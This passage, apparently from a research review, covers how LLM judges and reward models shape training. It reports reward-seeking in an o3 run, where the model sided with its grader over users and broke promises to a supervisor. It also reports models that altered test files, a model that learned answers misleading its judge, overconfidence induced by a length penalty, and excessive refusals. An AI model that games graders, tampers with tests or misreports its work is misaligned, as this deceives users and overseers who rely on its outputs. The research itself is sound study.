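The third stage is transfer over the whole run. To test whether the judge's preference caused the transfer, the researchers split each reward into the average of the two judges' scores and half the difference between them, then trained on the average alone in two settings. The model moved as far from its starting point as before, but the transfer disappeared. This is good causal evidence, though it comes from eight pairs of runs in each setting.

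The last stage is behavior, where the shift has to affect an answer the model would give on its own. A higher probability for "sloth" inside a fixed sentence may not make "Sloth" more likely as the first word of a reply. This helps explain why sampled answers rarely changed.

The account predicts the size of transfer moderately well, but not whether transfer will occur in a particular setting or run. The covariance changes as the model trains, and in some settings its sign reversed.

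### Other judges and undesirable traits

Kim and Choi detected no transfer in any individual setting when the judge came from the other model family. They also detected none in 16 tests with 8B judges, including judges from the same family as the trained model. These judges' preferences did affect their scores, but they favored different lists than the model's own judge did, and the correlation between their preferences and that judge's was at most 0.12.

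The tests with judges from other families may have missed an effect, especially since they used only eight pairs of runs per setting, while many of the main tests used at least 16. But the average effect was clearly smaller than with the model's own judge. Visible errors, in contrast, were shared by judges from different families. These judges rejected the same right answers in the experiment by Yue and Vance, and Zhou found that they also accepted convincing wrong answers. Using a judge from a different family may therefore block hidden preferences but leave shared mistakes in place.

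In 12 more settings, the judges preferred rude, harsh or persuasive answers but still saw only meaningless words or numbers. After 80 steps, Kim and Choi found a significant shift in six settings, four toward the judge's preference and two away from it. The largest shift made Qwen more likely to describe itself as harsh. The choices implied by the model's probabilities changed by at most one percentage point.

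These experiments show that a judge's scores can pass on a preference without any readable trace, but they give little evidence of how often this happens in ordinary training. The trained models had only 1 to 7 billion parameters, and the researchers gave the judges artificial preferences unrelated to the task. The successful tests also scored each text by the probability that the judge would write it, instead of asking the judge for a grade or verdict. Models that judge themselves, such as Kimi K2, meet the most favorable condition for transfer because the judge and the trained model are the same. But they compare answers in words, and the only test of that kind of verdict found weak or reversed transfer.

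### Learning what the grader wants

A model could also acquire a judge's bias by learning what the judge rewards and acting on that belief. If it believed that its judge scored long answers higher, it would write them whenever it expected that judge to grade it, and might stop if its belief changed. A simple habit of writing long answers would not depend on that belief.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) describe a test for reward-seeking developed at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organization. The test measures how much a model's actions change with its beliefs about what its grader rewards. When the grader rewards what the developers want, ordinary tests can't distinguish a reward-seeking model from one that follows its developers' intentions.

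The researchers therefore changed the beliefs. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, which claimed that the grader wanted one style of code and users or developers wanted the opposite. A second copy received documents with the preferences reversed. If R₁ is how often the first copy uses the style that its grader supposedly wants, and R₂ is how often the second copy uses that same style, the measure is

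gap = ln[R₁ / (1 − R₁)] − ln[R₂ / (1 − R₂)]

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. It matters that the grader's preference conflicts with someone else's, because a model told only that graders like a certain style might reasonably infer that users like it too.

They first tried the method on models deliberately trained to please graders, users or OpenAI's leadership. In most tests it correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please, but the model trained to please users still sided slightly with the grader on three of four sets of tasks.

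Højmark and colleagues then examined four stages of a reinforcement learning run for o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. The run focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the model increasingly sided with the grader over users, leadership and imaginary European laws. This shift toward the grader was clear on average but varied by task. The model's choices among the other three changed much less.

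The same method produced a larger change in a test of honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to finish the task. One set of documents claimed that the grader rewarded finishing tasks and that OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other set claimed the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Promise broken when the grader wants the task finished | Promise broken when the grader wants honesty | Gap in log-odds |
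|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The belief that the grader wanted the task finished multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 in the early version and about 68 in the late version. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports, also showed a much larger difference late in training.

The experiment shows that the late model used a belief about its grader when the researchers supplied one, but not that it had learned a particular judge's biases during its original training. The grader in the coding documents was also an automatic code grader. The evidence about growth comes from a single run. One alternative explanation is that later versions absorbed the documents better, but the researchers found that neither this nor several other explanations adequately accounted for the results.

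Højmark and colleagues also tested versions of gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 that had learned to cheat by altering test files when Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, trained them on coding problems. They measured how much the models' choice of coding style followed the grader's supposed preference. On short Python tasks, the average shift toward that preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. The documents described only a preference for one way of building lists and did not mention the test files or how to alter them.

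## Which corrections survive training?

A correction can improve a judge's performance on a test set without improving the model trained on its verdicts. Liu, Yu and colleagues first measured how well each of their smaller judges agreed with gpt-oss-120b, the reference judge, on a fixed set of answers. They then trained models on the smaller judges' verdicts and had the reference judge score the trained models. The table gives agreement as Krippendorff's alpha multiplied by 100.

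| Judge used in training | Agreement with the reference judge | Reference judge's scores for the trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| Qwen3-14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning learned by reinforcement learning alone | 86.0 | Rose, then fell |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning of medium length copied from the reference judge | 86.0 | Mixed |
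| Qwen3-4B, long reasoning copied from the reference judge | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| Qwen3-8B, long reasoning copied from the reference judge | 89.3 | Kept rising |

Training on verdicts from the judge with the highest agreement still led to a decline. Three judges had almost identical agreement, but the models trained on their verdicts performed quite differently.

### Judges that reason

When the judges gave a score without reasoning, their scores for the trained models climbed almost to the maximum of 9, while the reference judge's scores rose and then fell. With larger judges, the reference judge's scores peaked higher and fell later. Adding a KL penalty did not prevent the decline.

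Models trained with the best reasoning judges did not show this decline. The reference judge's scores for them rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. But Liu, Yu and colleagues read about 100 outputs from one of these models, based on Llama 3.1 8B, and found that it had learned to write answers that misled the judge instead of helping the user.

The same text misled a judge that was not used in training. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, GPT-4.1 preferred the Llama model's answers to Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time, which ranked this 8B model above Gemini 2.5. A second Llama model, trained with a reasoning judge that compared answers in pairs, came just behind OpenAI's o3 on both creative writing and difficult prompts. gpt-oss-120b still failed to detect such answers after its instructions were rewritten several times to target them.

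The usual decline is visible only because the reference judge rejects answers that the training judge accepts. If both judges have the same weakness, their scores rise together. The successful reasoning judges were trained on gpt-oss-120b's own reasoning, so they may have acquired its weaknesses along with its standards. This would explain why judges trained without that reasoning, or with only short versions of it, led to lower scores from the reference judge.

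A second judge, even a stronger one from another developer, is therefore not enough to check a trained model. People also need to read a sample of the model's answers, and the developer needs to test it on some tasks with known answers. Reasoning judges also take a lot of compute, and training with pairwise judges took about six times as long as training with judges that scored one answer at a time.

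### What averaging can remove

Using several judges helps to the extent that they make different mistakes. Suppose each judge's error on an answer has variance σ², and any two judges' errors have a correlation of ρ. The average of K judges then has an error variance of

σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/K]

If each judge's error variance σ² is 1, averaging five judges reduces the variance to 0.2 when their errors are independent, but only to 0.68 when the errors have a correlation of 0.6. At that correlation, no number of judges can bring the variance below 0.6.

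The same applies to a steady preference. In an earlier example, a bonus of 0.1 for long answers raised their share from 20% to 65% at β = 0.05. If only one of five judges gives that bonus, the average bonus is 0.02 and the share rises to 27%. If all five give it, the average stays at 0.1 and the share still rises to 65%.

Averaging several judges' scores can even make a model learn their shared bias faster in GRPO, which divides rewards by their spread within the group. Suppose the answers are equally good, each judge's independent random errors have a standard deviation of 1, and every judge gives long answers a bonus of 0.1. With one judge, the advantage of long answers exceeds that of short ones by about 0.1. Averaging four judges halves the random errors, so the difference grows to about 0.2. Averaging also increases the effect of real differences in quality, so the model learns to write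 better answers faster, as well as longer ones.

Panels of judges have kept the faults their members share. In one case, a five-judge vote still rejected most of the right answers about former states. Lamparth and colleagues describe a similar result from 2024 for panels of reward models. The panels selected better answers than single reward models did, but shared faults, such as overlong summaries, remained.

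### Dropping answers on which judges disagree

Liu, Harrington and colleagues used pairs of judges to train Qwen3-4B-Base on medical questions. Averaging the ratings of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-V3.1 gave a HealthBench score of 0.307, between the scores from using each judge alone (0.296 and 0.338). The best single judge, GPT-4o-mini, gave a score of 0.339.

They then dropped answers whose two ratings differed by more than 30% of the scale, or 1.2 points on a 1-to-5 scale. To drop an answer, the training program replaces its reward with the average reward of the answers kept from the same group. The dropped answer's advantage is then zero, so training makes it neither more nor less probable. Dropping about 5% of answers raised the score to 0.347.

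The best version also weighted each judge by its confidence. The program calculates an expected rating and its variance from the probabilities that a judge gives to the five ratings, then weights the judge by 1/(1 + variance). Suppose one judge gives a 4 all of its probability, and the other splits its probability evenly between 2 and 4. The second judge's expected rating is 3 with a variance of 1, so its weight is 0.5. The combined rating is (4 + 0.5 × 3)/1.5, or 3.67, compared with 3.5 for a plain average.

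| Judge or judges used in training | Graded by GPT-4o-mini | Graded by GLM-5.3-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.338 | 0.332 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.339 | 0.308 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, averaged | 0.307 | – |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, averaged, disagreements dropped | 0.347 | 0.322 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, weighted by confidence | 0.330 | – |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, weighted, disagreements dropped | 0.364 | 0.355 |

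The last column uses GLM-5.3-Flash as the grader, which matters because GPT-4o-mini was also a training judge. Under GLM-5.3-Flash, averaging and dropping no longer beat DeepSeek alone, and only the version that also used confidence kept a clear lead. Dropping disagreements is also not reliable by itself. When DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini gave whole-number ratings without confidence weights, it scored only 0.295, lower than either judge alone.

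The choice of threshold had large and irregular effects. For Gemini and DeepSeek, tested on 1,000 prompts, the score was 0.314 with no dropping, 0.301 with a threshold of 25%, 0.330 with 30% and 0.273 with 35%. The 35% threshold dropped only 2% of answers, so it is hard to see why it did so much worse than dropping none. Differences between training runs may account for some of these jumps. For the other pair, the researchers chose the 30% threshold on half of the prompts and confirmed it on the rest. This guards against a threshold that only suits certain prompts, but not against a lucky training run, because the same trained model answered both halves.

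On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions with an answer key, the best version scored 0.412 and the best single judge 0.406. The difference was not statistically significant over five training runs.

The two judges cost $4.46 in fees for a run of 100 steps and 6,400 answers. Using the larger GPT-4o as the only judge cost $18.42 and gave a lower score, 0.335.

### When one judge is right

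Dropping disagreements also discards cases where one judge has found a real fault. In one training example, the question was whether it is acceptable to overrule a girl who refuses to give bone marrow to her mother. The rubric required the answer to reject this, but the trained model's answer was that overruling her could be justified. GPT-4o-mini rated this answer 4.99 out of 5, and a newer DeepSeek model rated it 1.96. DeepSeek had applied the rubric correctly, but the filter removed its low rating.

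Suppose the other three answers in a group have rewards of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. DeepSeek's rating alone would give the faulty answer a reward of 0.39 and an advantage of about −1.5, so training would strongly discourage it. Averaging the two judges' ratings would give it a reward of about 0.70, close to the group's mean, and so an advantage near zero. Dropping the answer gives it an advantage of exactly zero. The filter therefore prevents the answer from being rewarded because of GPT-4o-mini's mistake, but the model doesn't learn that the answer was wrong.

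In four runs with these two judges, the filter dropped 25% of 25,600 answers. GPT-4o-mini had given the higher rating to 99.6% of the dropped answers, so the judges disagreed mostly because it was more lenient than the other.

A constant difference in leniency between the judges doesn't affect GRPO, but it does affect the filter. If GPT-4o-mini normally rates answers 1 point higher than DeepSeek, the filter drops an answer when that gap grows by 0.2. When DeepSeek rates an answer unusually high, the gap has to move 2.2 points in the other direction before the filter drops it. Subtracting each judge's average rating before comparing ratings would remove this imbalance, but the filter would still discard correct objections.

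Liu, Harrington and colleagues warn that the filter could discard cases where only one judge correctly flags a safety problem, and that it leaves biases the judges share. They tried to extract a training signal from the dropped answers, but this brought no improvement. All seven trained models they compared, including the two trained with panels, scored lower than the untrained model on 132 HealthBench prompts in the emergency category. This may reflect a weakness the judges share, though the rubrics could also be responsible.

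### Correcting the judge itself

A panel leaves each judge unchanged, while other methods try to remove a bias from the judge itself. Most of the evidence on how these other methods affect answers comes from reward models.

One approach changes the reward model's activations, the internal numbers from which it computes a score. In the version by Fein and colleagues, the researchers compare the activations for long and short answers to the same prompts and take the average difference as the direction that represents length. If v is that direction, scaled to length 1, they replace the final activations h with

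h − (h · v)v

which removes the part of h that lies along v. This needs no retraining, but it does need access to the model's internals.

A second approach, which Huang and colleagues published in 2025, works on the scores alone. It fits a smooth curve of reward against length over many answers, then subtracts the curve from the rewards.

Lamparth and colleagues tested both on five reward models. For each prompt, a small Llama model wrote 64 answers and the reward model selected the best. The table gives the length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rates of the corrected reward model's selections against the original's. A rate below 50% means the correction made the selected answers worse.

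| Reward model | Win rate, activations | Win rate, scores | Math accuracy, original | Math accuracy, activations | Math accuracy, scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 54.4% | 50.4% | 32.8% | 36.4% | 32.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 46.2% | 48.7% | 71.5% | 71.3% | 67.9% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 51.5% | 50.1% | 68.3% | 68.5% | 68.3% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 51.7% | 48.2% | 71.9% | 71.9% | 71.3% |
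| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 51.8% | 51.2% | 65.8% | 65.7% | 66.2% |

Changing the activations helped four of the five models on AlpacaEval, mostly by small amounts, and harmed the fifth. Correcting the scores had mixed results, although it succeeded by its own measure. The average correlation between reward and length, in absolute value, fell from 0.316 to 0.037 over all AlpacaEval answers but rose from 0.103 to 0.116 among answers to the same prompt.

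Suppose, for example, that one prompt has answers of 100 and 120 words that both score 1, and another has answers of 300 and 320 words that both score 3. Length doesn't affect the score within either prompt, but across all four answers the score rises by about 0.01 per word. Subtracting 0.01 per word removes that trend but leaves the longer answer to each prompt 0.2 below the shorter one. Selection and GRPO compare only answers to the same prompt, so the correction introduces a bias toward shorter answers.

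Developers can also retrain the reward model. Lamparth and colleagues collected results for several such methods:

- Balancing the lengths of preferred and rejected answers lowered one reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to guessing. In another team's test of the method, a GPT-4o judge preferred the resulting model's answers in 25% of comparisons and those of the model trained without balancing in 45%.
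- Splitting the reward model's output into a length score and a quality score, and using only the second, gave better models at equal length in the original study. A later study that compared models at the same training step found no advantage.
- Adding training pairs designed to break the link between reward and irrelevant features raised a model's length-corrected win rate from 33.5% to 52.5%. The reward model's accuracy on reasoning questions fell from 94.6% to 90.6%.

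To reduce self-preference, developers can change the judge's input. Removing the author's name is very easy, but training prompts rarely include one. Rewriting every answer in a common style would stop rewarding wording that is familiar to the judge. This would require one more model call per answer, or 6,400 in the medical runs. It would also hide real differences in clarity, and the rewriting model might correct or introduce mistakes.

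The evidence on rewriting answers is mixed, and it covers only judges' verdicts, not the models trained on them. In Mahbub and Feng's tests, replacing words with synonyms slightly reduced self-preference, but paraphrasing the competing answer increased it.

### A length penalty that changed more than length

A correction can also succeed on the bias it targets and make something else worse. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO for 600 steps, using Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B for the reward and subtracting a penalty for length:

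reward − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

At λ = 8, a response loses 0.8 points for a ten-token hedge, such as an admission of doubt. The researchers did four runs for each value of λ.

| Measure | Untrained | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per answer | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy, multiple choice (MMLU) | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy, open questions (TriviaQA) | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
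| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Correct answer has the higher confidence | 71% | 72% | 71% | 65% |

The last row is the probability that the model states higher confidence in a randomly chosen correct answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one, where 50% is chance. With λ = 8, answers became shorter as intended, and accuracy on multiple-choice questions held steady. But on open questions, the model was wrong more often, stated slightly more confidence, and gave less informative confidence ratings. Training without the penalty caused none of these changes, so the penalty was responsible. Sycophancy did not change significantly.

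Lamparth and colleagues' explanation is that hedging makes answers longer and reward models prefer a confident tone. Once training penalizes length, dropping the hedges raises the reward both by shortening the answer and by making it sound more confident. This fits the earlier finding that a hedge greatly lowers the reward for a correct answer.

The explanation does not account for all of the harm. Between λ = 0 and λ = 8, the gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew from 24 to 43 percentage points. Lower accuracy contributed 15 of those 19 points, and higher confidence contributed 4. A strong penalty might have damaged the model's answers directly, without shifting them toward confidence. The researchers did not measure whether the reward depended more on confidence after training, or whether the model declined to answer more often. The size of the drop in accuracy is also uncertain,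 since the 95% interval for accuracy at λ = 8 runs from 29% to 52%. At λ = 4, the changes in accuracy and confidence were too small to be conclusive.

The side effect may differ between setups. When Miao and colleagues (2025) used the same form of penalty with other models and a different reward model, the remaining problem was excessive refusals. They showed this through examples but did not compare refusal rates with those of an unpenalized model.

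### Why a fixed test set cannot settle the question

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can always show whether a correction removed a bias or displaced it, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. Their proof uses a simple case in which the original reward is the sum of an answer's length, confidence and quality, and the corrected reward leaves out length.

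Under a KL penalty, removing length from the reward changes the average of any other feature by

−Cov(length, feature) / β

where the covariance is over the starting model's answers. If long answers from that model tend to be better, removing the reward for length lowers quality. If they tend to be worse, it raises quality. The table shows four starting models at β = 1.

| Covariance of length with confidence | Covariance of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
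|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Bias removed |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Improvement with a side effect |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Displacement |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

All four cases use the same reward model, correction and test set, so their test scores are the same. Only the starting model differs, and the test doesn't use it.

This makes the result less surprising, because a test that ignores the starting model cannot predict an outcome that depends on it. The proof shows that misleading cases exist, but it doesn't show that they are common. Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2025 study of ten reward models in which accuracy on a fixed test was a fair guide to results, with a rank correlation of 0.75 for selecting the best of several answers and 0.61 for reinforcement learning.

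The argument also requires the test answers to differ from those of the starting model. If they come from the starting model and β is known, a tester can weight each answer by exp(reward/β) to estimate what training would produce. This works poorly when the favored answers are rare. In the earlier example, 0.1% of answers were long, and the optimum at β = 0.02 was 13%. A sample of 1,000 would contain one long answer on average, but the estimate would be 0% if it happened to contain none and 23% if it contained two.

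The definition of displacement is also broad, covering any change in an irrelevant feature, in either direction, that comes without a gain in quality. Confidence falls in the third row of the table, which a developer worried about overconfidence might welcome. It rose in the GRPO experiment, as the formula predicts if long answers tend to be less confident.

A tester can tell the outcomes apart by training one model with the original reward and another with the corrected reward, then comparing their new answers on quality and on the features that the correction did not target. Selecting the best of many answers can stand in for a full training run, though it is a rougher test. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and using two or more starting models of different origins. They also recommend reporting the spread of the rewards before and after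 the correction, because changing the scale acts like changing β but leaves a judge's rankings the same.

Even this comparison works only with a measure of quality that does not share the judge's biases, and it can rule out displacement only among the features the tester tracks.

### Thirty published corrections

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published methods for correcting biases in preference training and found that none had enough reported evidence to show that it had removed a bias rather than shifted it elsewhere.

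| Evidence on the quality of the resulting answers | Methods |
|---|---|
| Quality fell in at least one setting | 5 |
| Quality rose, but side effects were not fully measured | 12 |
| No measurement that isolates the method's effect | 13 |

For two of the five methods in the first row, the evidence of harm comes from Lamparth and colleagues' own test with 64 answers per prompt. One of the two, the activation method, improved the selections of four out of five reward models, so methods in this row do not necessarily fail most of the time. With another method in the row, a length penalty for DPO, the win rate on a summarization task fell from about 56% to 45% in one setting. The penalty's developers called the difference statistically insignificant, but Lamparth and colleagues estimate that it was significant.

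The review sets a high standard, and a missing measurement is not evidence that a method does harm. Several of the 12 methods in the second row made answers shorter and better by the measures their developers used. But none of the 30 studies measured the confidence of the trained model's answers, the feature that changed in the GRPO experiment. Most of the methods correct reward models or the DPO objective, so the review provides little evidence on how well corrections to prompted judges survive training.
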